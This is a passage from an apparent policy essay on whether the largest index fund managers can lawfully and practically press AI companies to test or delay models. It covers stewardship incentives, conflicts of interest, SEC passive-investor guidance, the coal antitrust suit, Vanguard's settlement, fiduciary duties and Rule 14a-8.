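Bebchuk and Hirst accept that the managers' size gives them a meaningful incentive, but think the incentive is too small to produce as much stewardship as investors would want. If BlackRock's 60 stewards cost $500,000 each, for example, the team costs $30 million a year. BlackRock, earning 0.5% of the gain, would recover that cost if the team added $6 billion a year to clients' holdings. That is less than 0.1% of the roughly $7 trillion clients have in index funds and accounts that hold shares. The team may well add that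 much, and a team five times as large may well be worth having for investors too.

Lund and Robertson (2023), in *Giant Asset Managers, the Big Three, and Index Investing*, add that the Big Three differ from one another and also run trillions of dollars in active funds, which gives them other incentives. For example, BlackRock's active fund managers have a reason to study individual AI companies closely, but a separate stewardship team votes the index funds' shares.

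### Which side does the record support?

In 2025 board contests, none of the Big Three backed more than 14% of dissident candidates, and Goswami reports that only one campaign won support from all three. Weak candidates could explain some of this, since companies often settle with strong challengers before the vote.

That explanation doesn't work for Air Products, an industrial gas company. In January 2025 the activist investor Mantle Ridge nominated four directors to its board and called for a new chief executive. BlackRock met with the company three times and also spoke with Mantle Ridge, and concluded that the activist had made a clear case for change. It supported one of the four candidates. Shareholders elected three, with 61% to 70% of the vote, and the chief executive lost his seat.

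The managers oppose boards more often on routine matters. *State Street Reports on 2025 Stewardship Activity* (Morrison, 2026) gives figures that imply State Street voted against about 18% of management proposals worldwide. BlackRock opposed about 10% of management's recommendations on directors, most often because a board had too few independent members. A fund manager can apply a rule like that to thousands of companies without knowing much about any of them.

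The record therefore fits Kahan and Rock's view when questions recur and cost little to address, and Bebchuk and Hirst's view when the fight is at a single company. Bannerman, in *Material focus BlackRock refocuses its 2026 voting stance*, sees a firmer tone in BlackRock's latest guidelines, which suggest it may be more willing to vote against boards that ignore repeated requests for disclosure.

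But the cost of stewardship can't explain why the Big Three opposed nearly all the AI proposals, because voting yes costs no more than voting no. The second part of Bebchuk and Hirst's theory fits better. A manager will defer to a company's executives if opposing them would cost it more in lost business than its share of the gain. In the Microsoft example, that share was worth $17.5 million. The manager would lose the same amount if a client with $3.5 billion in its index funds left for good, because it earns the same fee on each dollar a client deposits as on each dollar its funds gain from rising share prices.

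Some clients have left managers over stewardship. In 2024 a Texas school endowment withdrew $8.5 billion from BlackRock, which state officials accused of boycotting oil companies. In 2025 the People's Pension, a British retirement scheme, moved £28 billion (about $35 billion) away from State Street, partly because it wanted more attention to sustainability. At a fee of 0.05%, that account would have brought in $17.5 million a year, ten times the extra revenue from the 1% rise in Microsoft.

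So Fisch and colleagues are right that competition for savers' money can influence index managers. But the Texas and British clients wanted opposite things, and neither left because of AI. A manager has a commercial reason to press AI companies if enough large clients ask it to, and a commercial reason to keep quiet if more of them would object.

### BlackRock's data centres and stakes in AI labs

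In September 2024 BlackRock and Microsoft launched a partnership to build data centres and power supplies for AI. The other founding partners were the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX and Global Infrastructure Partners, an investment firm that BlackRock was buying. Nvidia and xAI joined in March 2025. The partners aimed to raise $30 billion from investors and, with borrowing, to spend up to $100 billion. In October 2025 the partnership, MGX and Global Infrastructure Partners agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers, which has about 50 sites in operation or planned, for about $40 billion including debt.

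Microsoft and Nvidia are therefore BlackRock's business partners, and it also votes about 8% of the shares in each. A slower AI race would probably reduce demand for computing power, and so reduce the profits from these data centres. Private infrastructure funds also charge much higher fees than index funds, and usually take a share of the profits too. If BlackRock managed $10 billion of the partnership's money for 1% a year, it would earn $100 million in fees, as much as it would from $200 billion in index funds at 0.05%.

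That would still be less than half a percent of BlackRock's 2025 revenue of about $24 billion. Not every request would threaten it. Independent safety tests needn't reduce demand for data centres much, whereas a long pause in training might leave some without tenants.

BlackRock also has money in AI labs. Anthropic named funds affiliated with BlackRock among the investors in its September 2025 funding round, and xAI named BlackRock among its investors in December 2024. These stakes complicate BlackRock's interests because restraint at Microsoft alone might help Anthropic, but restraint at every lab could lower the value of all the labs.

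Vanguard's record suggests that these investments aren't the main reason for BlackRock's votes. Vanguard has no comparable AI infrastructure partnership. It is owned by its own funds, and Bebchuk and Hirst observe that it seems to set its fees too low to make a profit. Yet it has supported even fewer AI proposals than BlackRock. The data centres could still affect what BlackRock asks for in private, which outsiders can't check.

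### Do business ties change votes?

All three managers also earn money from companies' retirement plans. In 2017, 401(k) plans, the main workplace retirement accounts in the United States, supplied 14% of BlackRock's American client assets, 20% of Vanguard's and 17% of State Street's, according to figures that Bebchuk and Hirst cite. A committee of employees often chooses a plan's administrator and funds, and senior executives may influence the choice.

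The big AI companies are among these clients. Vanguard has administered Google's 401(k) plan, and Microsoft's plan has offered BlackRock's target-date funds, which shift from shares to bonds as a saver gets older.

*Ties That Bind* (Cvijanović, Dasgupta and Zachariadis, 2016) tested whether this kind of business affects votes, using data from 2003 to 2011. After allowing for the proxy adviser ISS's advice and the size of each holding, it found that fund managers were more likely to side with executives at companies that gave them business. The pattern appeared only on shareholder proposals and was stronger when the result was close. Nearly all AI votes have been on shareholder proposals, and the one at Netflix in 2024 was fairly close.

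Davis and Kim (2007), by contrast, found that fund managers treated clients and other companies alike, but that managers with more business from corporate clients voted with executives more often at all companies. Bebchuk and Hirst consider this general favouritism the bigger problem. A manager can try to please both current and future clients by adopting a voting policy that most executives like.

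These studies show an association, which may arise partly because companies prefer to hire managers who already trust executives. None of the studies covers AI proposals, and no public evidence shows that a retirement plan or a data-centre deal changed one of the Big Three's votes on AI.

The managers say they keep stewardship separate from sales. BlackRock's policies are meant to prevent undue influence on its votes, and its internal auditors periodically review the stewardship team. BlackRock also hands some votes to an outside firm when it has an obvious conflict of interest. The chief executive of Cisco, a maker of networking equipment, sits on BlackRock's board, so BlackRock took its voting recommendations for Cisco's December 2025 meeting from Glass Lewis.

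BlackRock's use of an outside firm's voting recommendations should make it harder for a salesperson to ask for a favour on behalf of Microsoft. It does much less to prevent general favouritism, because BlackRock checks each year that the recommendations follow its own voting guidelines. If those guidelines are too lenient towards executives, the recommendations will be too.

### What could a steward learn about an AI model?

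Even a manager with no conflicts of interest would have to know what to ask for. Fisch and colleagues concede that index managers lack the company-specific knowledge to deal with operational problems, and deciding whether a new AI model is safe to release is a highly specialised problem.

The managers' published accounts of their discussions about AI mostly concern how boards are organised. BlackRock's main example of AI oversight in 2025 is HubSpot, a marketing-software company, which asked for a meeting and described how its board committees handle AI. Vanguard heard that boards were recruiting directors to fill gaps in AI knowledge and overseeing AI's opportunities as well as its risks. State Street's *Asset Stewardship Activity Report* (2025) highlights a paper the firm published early that year on the opportunities and risks of emerging technologies. No one could learn from any of this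 whether a particular model can help to make a weapon or evade its operators' control.

The directors a steward meets may not know either. The company's safety researchers would, but they rarely attend meetings with investors. Securities rules also limit what a company can tell one shareholder in private. If it reveals something important that the public doesn't know, the shareholder normally has to keep it secret and stop trading the stock. That is awkward for index funds, which trade almost every day as savers add and withdraw money.

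A better source is the published work of outside testers, such as the nonprofit METR and the UK AI Security Institute. A steward could compare their findings with the company's safety reports and ask the board about any differences. This would be harder at Microsoft and Amazon for the models they sell but didn't develop, because their directors may know little more about OpenAI's or Anthropic's testing than the public does.

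A steward with no technical training could still learn a lot by asking all five companies who can stop a release, whether anyone ever has, whether the outside testers chose their own tests, and how long those testers had. It would be useful to know if a company has never delayed a model for safety reasons and can't say what would make it do so. But the answers wouldn't show whether a six-month delay would make a model safer, or whether two more weeks of tests would do as well.

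A manager would need specialists for that, and it could afford them. Three experts at $500,000 each would cost $1.5 million a year. If fees are worth 0.5% of any gain, as in the Microsoft example, the experts would cover their cost by adding $300 million a year, or 0.02%, to Vanguard's $1.4 trillion stake in the five companies. Even at $2 million each, closer to what AI labs pay, they would need to add less than 0.1%. Bebchuk and Hirst's theory predicts the worst neglect at small companies, where even a large percentage gain brings the manager almost nothing. The five AI companies are so large that the fees from a small percentage gain would pay for a small team.

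The managers could also share the cost of research. Bebchuk and Hirst suggest sharing outside research as one way to encourage stewardship, and BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street already use research from proxy advisers. A testing organisation could sell all three the same analysis of a new model, and each could then decide separately what to ask the company and how to vote.

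## May index managers lawfully press AI companies to slow down?

An index manager may lawfully ask an AI company how it tests its models, and may vote against directors who oversee the testing badly. Its legal risk is greater if it makes its support for directors depend on a particular change, and much greater if it joins other managers in asking competing companies to slow down. Thirteen states sued the Big Three, alleging that they did something similar with coal companies. Vanguard settled in February 2026 with promises that also limit what it can ask of AI companies, while BlackRock and State Street chose to fight the case.

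### Why the managers need passive status

The Big Three report their large stakes on Schedule 13G, the short form for investors who aren't trying to influence who controls a company. An institution that uses this form must also have acquired its shares in the normal course of business (Erekson, Hoang and Lyman, *SEC Division of Corporate Finance Updates C&DIs*, 2025). Other investors who pass 5% must file the longer Schedule 13D within five business days and describe any plans for the company. Lawyers call the lighter treatment of 13G filers passive status.

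An index-fund manager can legally give up passive status. Activist hedge funds file 13D and then press companies as hard as they like. But the switch would be awkward for an index fund, because a manager that moves from 13G to 13D because its intentions have changed can't vote its shares or buy more until ten days after it files. If savers put $1 billion into an S&P 500 fund during that time, when Nvidia makes up 7.55% of the index, the fund ought to buy $75.5 million of Nvidia shares but couldn't buy any. If Nvidia's annual meeting fell in the same period, the manager couldn't vote its shares there either.

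For years this risk seemed small. Under earlier guidance from the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), an investor could discuss executive pay, environmental issues and some governance topics with management and, "without more", keep its passive status (Gez, Levi and colleagues, 2025). The staff narrowed this guidance on February 11, 2025. According to Morrison's *New C&DI Seeks to Clarify Shareholder Engagements That May Disqualify 13G Eligibility* (2025), the new guidance concerns investors who hold directors accountable when a company fails to adopt a practice they want. A manager can still explain its views and how they might affect its votes, but it may lose passive status if it recommends a specific change and states or implies that it will oppose the company's directors unless they make it.

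BlackRock can vote against the head of a Microsoft board committee because Microsoft refuses outside safety tests, but it risks its passive status if it tells Microsoft beforehand that its vote depends on those tests. Such a threat is usually more useful than the vote itself because the company can respond before the vote. State Street's 2017 warning to all-male boards worked this way, but repeating such a warning in private meetings would now be risky.

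BlackRock and Vanguard paused their meetings with companies shortly after the guidance came out, while they worked out what their staff could still say, and resumed them within weeks. Cleary Gottlieb's *New SEC Staff Guidance on "Passive Investor" Status for Schedule 13G* (2025) predicted that large investors would become more cautious and that companies would face less pressure from them but also get less informative feedback. Meetings have since moved in that direction. Managers still meet many companies, but they often begin by disclaiming any wish to influence control, then mostly ask questions and listen.

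The SEC (2017) keeps its staff's interpretations in a single collection, which it last updated on November 17, 2026. Staff guidance can change without a new law or rule, so a manager planning to press AI companies to slow down would need to check the current wording.

### The coal lawsuit

On November 27, 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street in federal court. Two more states joined in January. The states allege that the managers used their shares in nine competing coal companies to reduce the supply of coal and raise its price. Together the three managers owned between 25% and 34% of each of seven companies, and about 8% and 11% of the other two.

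The states' account begins with two climate groups. BlackRock and State Street joined Climate Action 100+ in 2020, and all three managers joined the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative in 2021. Members of the second group promised to use their votes and engagement to help bring the emissions of all the assets they managed to net zero by 2050. The states argue that a coal company can realistically reach net zero only by mining less coal, so the promises amounted to a plan to cut output. BlackRock and State Street then voted against directors at coal companies over climate disclosure, and Vanguard met with executives from at least four of the companies.

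Between 2019 and 2022, the price of thermal coal, which power stations burn, rose 25.5%, while the listed thermal coal producers in the case cut their output 19.2%. In the southern Powder River Basin, a large mining region in Wyoming, listed companies cut output 18.2%, but privately owned companies raised theirs 6.1%.

The managers answer that the pandemic made demand collapse in 2020, that output rose from then until 2022, and that American coal has been declining for decades. ESG Dive reports that BlackRock called the case "absurd" and warned that making managers sell their coal shares would leave the coal companies short of capital. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Vanguard Settles on ESG* (2026) attributes the fall in coal production to cheaper renewable energy. The private companies' growth is some evidence against that explanation, but the data cover one region and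 compare only two years.

The states rely on two federal laws. Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids acquiring or using a company's shares where the effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". A safe harbour exempts investors who buy shares solely for investment and don't use them to reduce competition. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so to win under it the states must prove that the managers agreed with each other. They don't have to prove this under Section 7, which a single manager could break by itself.

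The states also claim that the managers agreed to make the coal companies disclose their production plans, which would have helped the companies coordinate. BlackRock faces separate consumer-protection claims for telling savers that certain funds didn't pursue environmental goals while allegedly using those funds' shares to pursue them.

In May 2025 the two federal antitrust agencies, the Federal Trade Commission and the U.S. Department of Justice, backed the states' reading of the law. Their *Statement of Interest of the Federal Trade Commission and the United States* (2025) distinguishes ordinary stewardship, such as talking to a board about its size, oversight or public reporting, from using shares in competing companies to make them compete less. The agencies reject good intentions as a defence, pointing out that airlines couldn't excuse price-fixing by saying that fewer flights meant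 less carbon.

One of the agencies' examples is especially bad for index managers. An investor may press a company to leave one market for a more profitable one, but the same pressure could be illegal if the investor also owns shares in a competitor that gains from the exit. A hedge fund that owned shares only in Microsoft could therefore demand, with little antitrust risk, that Microsoft stop building large AI models. The same demand from BlackRock, Vanguard or State Street could be illegal because they also own shares in Microsoft's competitors.

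### What the judge decided

On August 1, 2025, Judge Jeremy Kernodle of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas dismissed three consumer-law claims under Louisiana and Nebraska statutes and let the other 18 claims proceed. At this stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the *Memorandum Opinion and Order on Motions to Dismiss* (2025) establishes only that the managers would have broken the law if the states can prove what they allege.

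The managers first argued that the safe harbour clearly protected passive minority investors. At the hearing they conceded that even an institutional investor could lose that protection by how it used its shares. Kernodle found that voting and meeting with companies to cut coal output would be such a use, though he left the managers free to show later that they qualify. He also thought their stakes were large enough to influence the coal companies. In 1957 the Supreme Court had found that the chemical company du Pont broke Section 7 with a 23% stake in General Motors, partly because the rest of the shares were so widely scattered.

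Kernodle called the alleged conspiracy a "close call". By joining the same climate groups, the managers had made a promise to the public, which didn't prove that they had made promises to each other. But they had acted in similar ways at similar times, and BlackRock and Vanguard had joined the net-zero group on the same day. Kernodle added that the managers shared a moral motive, to limit climate change, and a financial one, because their coal shares would earn more if prices rose. Cleary Gottlieb's *Shareholder Engagement Considerations in light of Texas v. Blackrock* (2025) notes that he also relied on the managers' meetings with coal companies and their similar votes on disclosure.

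An agreement among coal companies to cut output would be illegal per se, meaning that nobody would have to prove it did any harm. Kernodle declined to apply that rule to investors who don't mine coal themselves, because courts have no experience with this kind of agreement. Under the test called the rule of reason, the states must instead prove that the agreement harmed competition.

Kernodle knew of no earlier court decision on whether owning shares in competing companies can break Section 7. He stressed that the alleged offence was using the shares, not merely owning them. Under this ruling, an index fund can therefore keep buying shares in every AI company in its index. Its manager becomes legally vulnerable when it starts making requests of those companies, as AI-safety campaigners want it to.

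The case is still pending. BlackRock and State Street asked in March 2026 for judgment in their favour on part of it, and the states filed their response in April, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*. NTD's *Vanguard, World's 2nd Largest Fund Manager, Settles Coal Lawsuit With States* reports that the trial is targeted for 2028. The states want damages and penalties, and in their original complaint they also asked for an order that could force the managers to sell shares.

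A change of attorney general in Texas could affect the case before then. The suit began under Ken Paxton, a Republican, but Texas elected a Democrat, Nathan Johnson, to succeed him in November 2026, as Law360 reports in *Democrat Nathan Johnson Wins Race For Texas AG*. Even if Johnson withdrew Texas, the other twelve states could continue.

### What did Vanguard promise?

Vanguard signed its settlement on February 25, 2026. It denied wrongdoing, agreed to pay $29.5 million, and said that settling "allows us to put this distraction behind us", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Vanguard Settles Collusion Suit for $29.5 Million* (2026). It also agreed to offer voting choice more widely and to give the states documents and witnesses that could help their case against BlackRock and State Street.

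The most important part for AI is a list of "Passivity Commitments", which last five years and cover the American shares in the U.S. funds that Vanguard itself advises. In the text published as the Missouri Attorney General's Office's *Settlement Agreement* (2026), Vanguard makes these promises, among others:

- It will not try to direct a company's business strategy or operations.
- It will not nominate directors, submit shareholder proposals or ask other shareholders for their proxies.
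- It will not sell shares, or threaten to sell them, to make a company do something or stop doing it.
- It will leave PRI, the responsible-investment network, and stay out of organisations that advocate specific output or emissions targets.

The promise not to threaten a sale barely constrains Vanguard's index funds, because they can't sell a company that is still in the index. The promise not to try to direct companies' operations matters much more. Vanguard would break it by asking Nvidia to sell fewer chips or Microsoft to postpone a model. Vanguard would probably also have to stay out of an investor group that campaigned for a cap on the computing power used in AI training, because the group might count as advocating output targets.

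The agreement does not forbid Vanguard from voting against directors. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights goes further than the text when it writes that Vanguard will no longer oppose directors, or threaten to, as a way of changing companies' environmental and social conduct. Vanguard must tell each company, before or at the start of a meeting, that nothing it raises is meant to make its support for any director depend on the company taking action, and that it can't discuss how it will vote. A later clause confirms that Vanguard may vote and engage on corporate governance, including a board's oversight processes, to protect long-term value at that company.

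All of this voting must serve the financial interests of the funds' investors. Vanguard could therefore vote against a Microsoft director who had neglected the risks of AI if it believed the neglect threatened investors' returns, but it couldn't warn the director first. It also couldn't oppose a director purely to protect the public, because its votes must serve investors financially, rather than because of any special rule about directors.

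Lawyers and politicians disagree about how much Vanguard gave up. *Attorney General Hilgers Secures Industry-Changing Agreement from Vanguard* (Nebraska Attorney General's Office, 2026) calls Vanguard's commitments the strongest in the industry. *Vanguard Settles Texas Coal Antitrust Suit* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) says they describe normal practice. *Vanguard Settlement in Coal Suit Reframes Investment Stewardship Debate* (Today's General Counsel) says they mostly restate existing duties and calls the withdrawal from climate organisations the biggest concession.

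The commitments in Vanguard's settlement resemble what it was already doing, including its statement at the start of meetings. But the SEC can relax its guidance, and a manager that files Schedule 13D can press a company as hard as it likes. Filing that form wouldn't release Vanguard from its commitments, which run until February 2031 and may cover some of the most important years of AI development.

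The payment also gives the other two managers a reason for caution. In the earlier example of a campaign that raised Microsoft's value by 1%, all the extra fees the manager would ever collect were worth $17.5 million. Vanguard paid $29.5 million, plus its legal fees, to settle its part of a lawsuit it might have won.

### One manager asks one company for a safety report

Suppose BlackRock asks Microsoft to publish a report on how it tests its most capable AI models. A plaintiff suing under Section 1 would need to show an agreement that restrains trade, and a promise to publish a report doesn't restrain trade. Under Section 7, the plaintiff would have to show that BlackRock used its roughly 8% stake in a way likely to lessen competition substantially. This claim would almost certainly fail, because Microsoft would remain free to choose its products and prices. BlackRock could also invoke the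 safe harbour and point out that the federal agencies list oversight and public reporting among the normal subjects of stewardship.

The contents of the report could still create legal problems. The coal states object to disclosures that let each company work out how much its competitors planned to mine. A report that gave Microsoft's launch dates for the next two years, or the computing power it planned to use, could likewise help AI companies coordinate. A report on tests of models already on sale would avoid this problem.

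Asking Microsoft to delay a model would be riskier for BlackRock, even if it acted alone. BlackRock owns large stakes in Alphabet and Amazon, which would gain customers from the delay, so a plaintiff could accuse it of using its Microsoft shares to help Microsoft's competitors. The plaintiff would have to show that an 8% shareholder had influenced the decision, and that competition in the whole market suffered even though customers could go elsewhere. BlackRock's best answer would be that it was trying to spare Microsoft the cost of an accident. That answer would be more convincing if BlackRock had evidence of a fault in the model.

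### One manager asks every company for the same test

Suppose BlackRock asks Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta to let outside experts test their models before release. BlackRock has no agreement with another investor, but a plaintiff could claim that the four companies had agreed with each other through BlackRock.

The agencies' statement bases this on *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). A manager of two cinema companies sent the same letter to eight film distributors, told them that all eight were receiving it, and asked them to restrict later showings of certain films. The distributors imposed the restrictions. The Supreme Court held that they could be guilty of conspiracy without a prior agreement, because each knew the plan called for joint action and took part.

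A plaintiff in the AI case would have to show that each company knew its competitors had received the same invitation and joined on that understanding, and that the result harmed competition. Much would depend on how BlackRock made the request. A published policy that applied to every company in its funds would be fairly safe, but a promise to Microsoft that Alphabet would also agree to the tests would look much more like an invitation to a conspiracy.

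Index managers could press AI companies more effectively by assuring each one that its competitors will also slow down. As shareholders in all of the companies, they are well placed to give such assurances. Unfortunately, antitrust law makes doing so especially risky.

BlackRock could defend the tests as a form of quality certification. Kernodle's ruling discusses a 1980s case in which a trade association licensed its logo for products that met its standards, and an appeals court declined to treat this as automatically illegal. Manufacturers could still sell products without the logo, and customers could still buy them. BlackRock would be in a similar position if each AI company chose its own testers and could still release a model that failed. If BlackRock insisted that every model pass before going on sale, a court might see the test as a limit on output.

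A Section 7 claim would be harder to prove at Alphabet and Meta because their founders control both companies. A plaintiff would struggle to show that BlackRock's shares had caused either company to do anything.

### All three managers ask for a delay

If BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street signed a letter asking the same four companies to postpone their next models by six months, they would give a plaintiff direct evidence that the managers had agreed with each other, which the coal states don't have. If they also agreed to vote together, they would face a separate problem under securities law, which treats investors who do this as a group and adds up their shares. The group would own about 22% of Microsoft, close to du Pont's stake in General Motors.

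If the court followed Kernodle and applied the rule of reason, the plaintiff would still have to prove harm. The plaintiff would need to define a market, such as the sale of advanced AI models to businesses, and show that the delay left customers with higher prices or worse products. The managers could reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and others were free to keep releasing models. They could also argue that the companies had their own reasons to wait, but that would be harder to believe if all four waited exactly six months.

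Proving that an agreement raised prices can be difficult. Michigan accused oil companies of colluding to delay the move to clean energy, but in September 2026 a court dismissed the case because it wasn't convinced that the alleged conspiracy had directly caused consumers to overpay, as Drugmand reports in *Court Nixes Michigan's Novel Antitrust Case Targeting Big Oil* (2026). Customers of AI companies would face a similar problem if they had to estimate the price of an unreleased model.

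The managers would face much greater legal risk if the AI companies promised each other to wait. Such a promise would be an agreement between competitors to limit output, which is normally illegal per se, and managers who arranged it could be liable as members of the conspiracy.

The natural defence is that the delay would make AI safer, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss prices with a potential client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to cut corners on buildings and bridges, endangering the public. The Court held that a defendant can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is unreasonable. Only Congress can create an exception for a dangerous industry.

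The argument for a delay to stop a dangerous AI race is much the same as the one for the engineers' ban, since it assumes that competition will produce unsafe models. The managers might reply that a disaster would reduce the supply of AI far more than a six-month pause would. But they would have to prove the danger before any disaster had happened, and a judge could still treat their argument as a request to be excused from competition.

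The *Professional Engineers* decision leaves room for rules that help competition work. Customers can't easily tell how safe a model is, so a shared testing standard might help them compare models and choose the safer ones. This is a reasonable defence of common tests, but it doesn't justify making every company wait six months regardless of what the tests find.

A plaintiff could use common-ownership theory against the managers. Under that theory, shareholders who own every competitor profit when those companies compete less, so the Big Three would have had a financial motive for the delay. In the coal case, Kernodle counted such a motive as evidence of conspiracy. Campaigners who tell index managers that a slower race would make them richer are therefore also giving future plaintiffs an argument.

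The damages could be large. Customers who prove that an illegal agreement made them overpay can recover three times the overcharge, and each member of a conspiracy is liable for the full amount. If the delay cost customers $1 billion, they could claim $3 billion from a single manager.

Lobbying would be safer, because the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases from the 1960s, lets companies jointly ask the government for a law even if it would restrict competition. The Big Three could therefore ask Congress together to require safety tests or a delay. A law would also bind OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies in which the managers have few or no votes. The managers could instead ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a private agreement, but its position in the coal case suggests that it would.

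### What do managers owe the savers in their funds?

A request that complied with antitrust law could still breach a manager's duties to its client, which in this case is the fund. An investment manager is a fiduciary, so it must act in its clients' interests. Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, it must take reasonable care over their money and not put its own interests, or anyone else's, ahead of theirs.

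A 1974 law called ERISA sets stricter rules for workplace retirement plans. The people who run a plan must act solely in the interest of its members, and the Supreme Court held in 2014 that this means their financial interest. In January 2025 a federal judge in Texas ruled that American Airlines had been disloyal to its employees because it let BlackRock, which managed much of their retirement money, pursue environmental aims as a shareholder. The judge later awarded no damages because the employees hadn't shown that they lost anything. Still, the decision gives other employers a reason to ask how their investment managers vote.

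These duties give managers wide latitude to urge caution about AI when the danger is to the company itself. A manager that supports outside tests at Microsoft for this reason doesn't need to be certain that the tests will help. Courts mostly ask whether a fiduciary investigated properly and reached a reasonable conclusion, so a manager that consulted experts and wrote down its reasons would be hard to sue.

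A manager would find it harder to justify a request that costs the AI company money but protects the rest of the portfolio. The law doesn't clearly forbid this, because the manager's client is the fund, and the fund may gain overall. But the manager would need good evidence, for each fund separately, that the other companies would gain more than the AI companies lost. Vanguard's settlement requires the firm to seek the best long-term returns for "each fund", which leaves some room for this argument, but the clause that protects its governance work refers only to value at the particular company.

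An index manager can't rely on saving lives alone as a reason to press an AI company to slow down, unless the fund told its investors that it would consider such goals or they chose a voting policy that does. Without either, a manager that asked for a delay purely to reduce the risk of human extinction would be on weak legal ground. It would have to base its case on the investments that a catastrophe would destroy.

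Antitrust law and fiduciary duty place conflicting demands on a manager. To satisfy its clients, it has to show that restraint would make them money. But if it counts the profits that Alphabet would gain while Microsoft waited, it gives an antitrust plaintiff evidence of a motive to weaken competition. The coal states accuse the managers of violating both, by sacrificing investors' returns to climate goals and by earning illegal profits from expensive coal. A careful manager would therefore base its case on the accident losses it hoped to prevent and leave out any gains from weaker competition.

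## What happens if companies no longer have to put shareholder proposals to a vote?

None of the Big Three files shareholder proposals, so they vote on AI only when another shareholder puts it on the ballot. Rule 14a-8, a federal rule from 1942, makes it cheap to do so by requiring American companies to include qualifying proposals in their proxy materials. On September 16, 2026, the SEC proposed to abolish the rule. If the rule is abolished, most AI proposals will probably disappear from ballots, because few campaigners can afford to collect votes themselves. Index managers would still vote on directors, but a company could not easily tell from a vote against a director that the manager wanted, for example, a safety test.

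### What the rule gives a small shareholder

A shareholder can usually make a proposal at an annual meeting, but by then nearly everyone else has voted by proxy. A proposal that isn't on the proxy form therefore has almost no chance, as the one made from the floor of Amazon's 2026 meeting showed. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the SEC adopted its shareholder-proposal rule because it considered proxy materials misleading if they left out a proposal management knew about.

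Under the rule, anyone who has held $2,000 of a company's stock for three years can submit one proposal of up to 500 words. Shareholders with larger holdings qualify sooner. The company can leave a proposal out if, for example, it concerns ordinary business or the company has already done most of what the shareholder is asking for.

A company can also refuse a proposal if a recent one on much the same subject got less than 5% support on its first vote, 15% on its second or 25% on its third. Shareholders have voted twice on AI training data proposals at both Alphabet and Meta, and in 2026 support was 12.3% at Alphabet and 10.2% at Meta. Both companies could refuse these proposals in 2027 even if the SEC keeps its rule requiring companies to put proposals to a vote. If the Big Three voted against both proposals, switching their votes would have raised support to about 21% and 19%, enough to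 keep the subject on the ballot for another year.

The 25% threshold is especially hard to reach at founder-controlled companies. Mark Zuckerberg's votes limit support at Meta to about 31%, so a proposal on its third vote needs roughly four fifths of other shareholders' votes to guarantee that it can be resubmitted.

### How the SEC stopped refereeing

For decades, a company that wanted to leave out a proposal first asked the SEC's staff whether they agreed that it could. The staff's answer wasn't binding, but companies and investors generally followed it. Companies made more than 378 such requests in the 2025 season, according to *Considerations for Shareholder Proposals in a Post-Rule 14a-8 World* (2026), by Ising, Mueller and colleagues at Gibson Dunn, a law firm that advises companies on these disputes.

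On November 17, 2025, the SEC's staff stopped answering most requests to leave out shareholder proposals, citing a backlog from the government shutdown. Under the temporary replacement that Keel, May and colleagues describe in *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review*, if a company stated that it had a reasonable basis for leaving out a proposal, the staff sent a letter saying they wouldn't object, without checking whether the company was right. They stopped sending those letters on August 14, 2026. A company must still file its reasons at least 80 days before its final proxy statement, but a shareholder who disagrees now has to negotiate, campaign or sue. Six shareholders went to court in the 2026 proxy season.

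Under the new system, Amazon faced votes on fewer of the proposals it tried to exclude. In 2025 it tried to exclude 12. Glass Lewis reports that the SEC staff agreed with Amazon on five, shareholders withdrew three, and four went to a vote. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none went to a vote. But the number of contested proposals that didn't reach a vote hardly changed, from eight to seven. Alphabet tried to exclude only one proposal in 2026, and Meta none.

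Other companies were more careful. Ising and colleagues write that companies excluded fewer proposals in 2026 than before, perhaps because they no longer had the SEC staff's approval to protect them. SEC Chairman Paul Atkins said the change had not caused the chaos people feared, according to *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime*. That seems fair for the market as a whole. But few small shareholders can afford to sue a company like Amazon, and a company willing to risk a lawsuit can now keep out a proposal that the staff might have told it to include.

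President Trump added to the pressure on December 11, 2025, with Executive Order 14366, which mainly targeted proxy advisers such as ISS and Glass Lewis. The order also told the SEC to consider revising or rescinding rules that conflicted with its aims, including Rule 14a-8. *Petition on SEC Rule 14a-8 Reform*, a request from investors who want to keep the rule, notes that the order asked the SEC to consider curtailing environmental and social proposals in particular.

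The Big Three have their own voting policies, so weakening proxy advisers would affect them less than it would affect smaller investors. But a proposal about AI that the Big Three oppose needs about two thirds of the other votes to pass, and advice from the proxy adviser ISS appears to influence many of those votes.

### Is the rule worth keeping?

The SEC's main argument for rescinding Rule 14a-8 is legal. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 lets the SEC regulate how companies ask shareholders for their proxies. But Atkins (2026), in *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8, Amend Rule 14a-4*, argues that Congress never authorised the SEC to decide which subjects deserve a shareholder vote, and that this decision belongs to the states. The SEC's fact sheet, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), also gives policy reasons. It says that the rule has become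 a way to influence companies in ways that go beyond its original purpose, that it makes the SEC judge questions of state law, and that it has kept states from developing their own rules.

The reasoning from 1942 answers part of the legal argument well, because telling absent shareholders what they will miss is disclosure, which Congress did authorize the SEC to regulate. It is a weaker defence of the SEC's many decisions about which subjects are proper for shareholder proposals. Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, so they could reject the SEC's new view of its powers as easily as its old one.

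The legal argument also affects who could restore the rule. If the SEC abolished it only because it thought proposals were wasteful, a later SEC could bring it back, but if a court agreed that the SEC never had the power to adopt the rule, only Congress could restore it.

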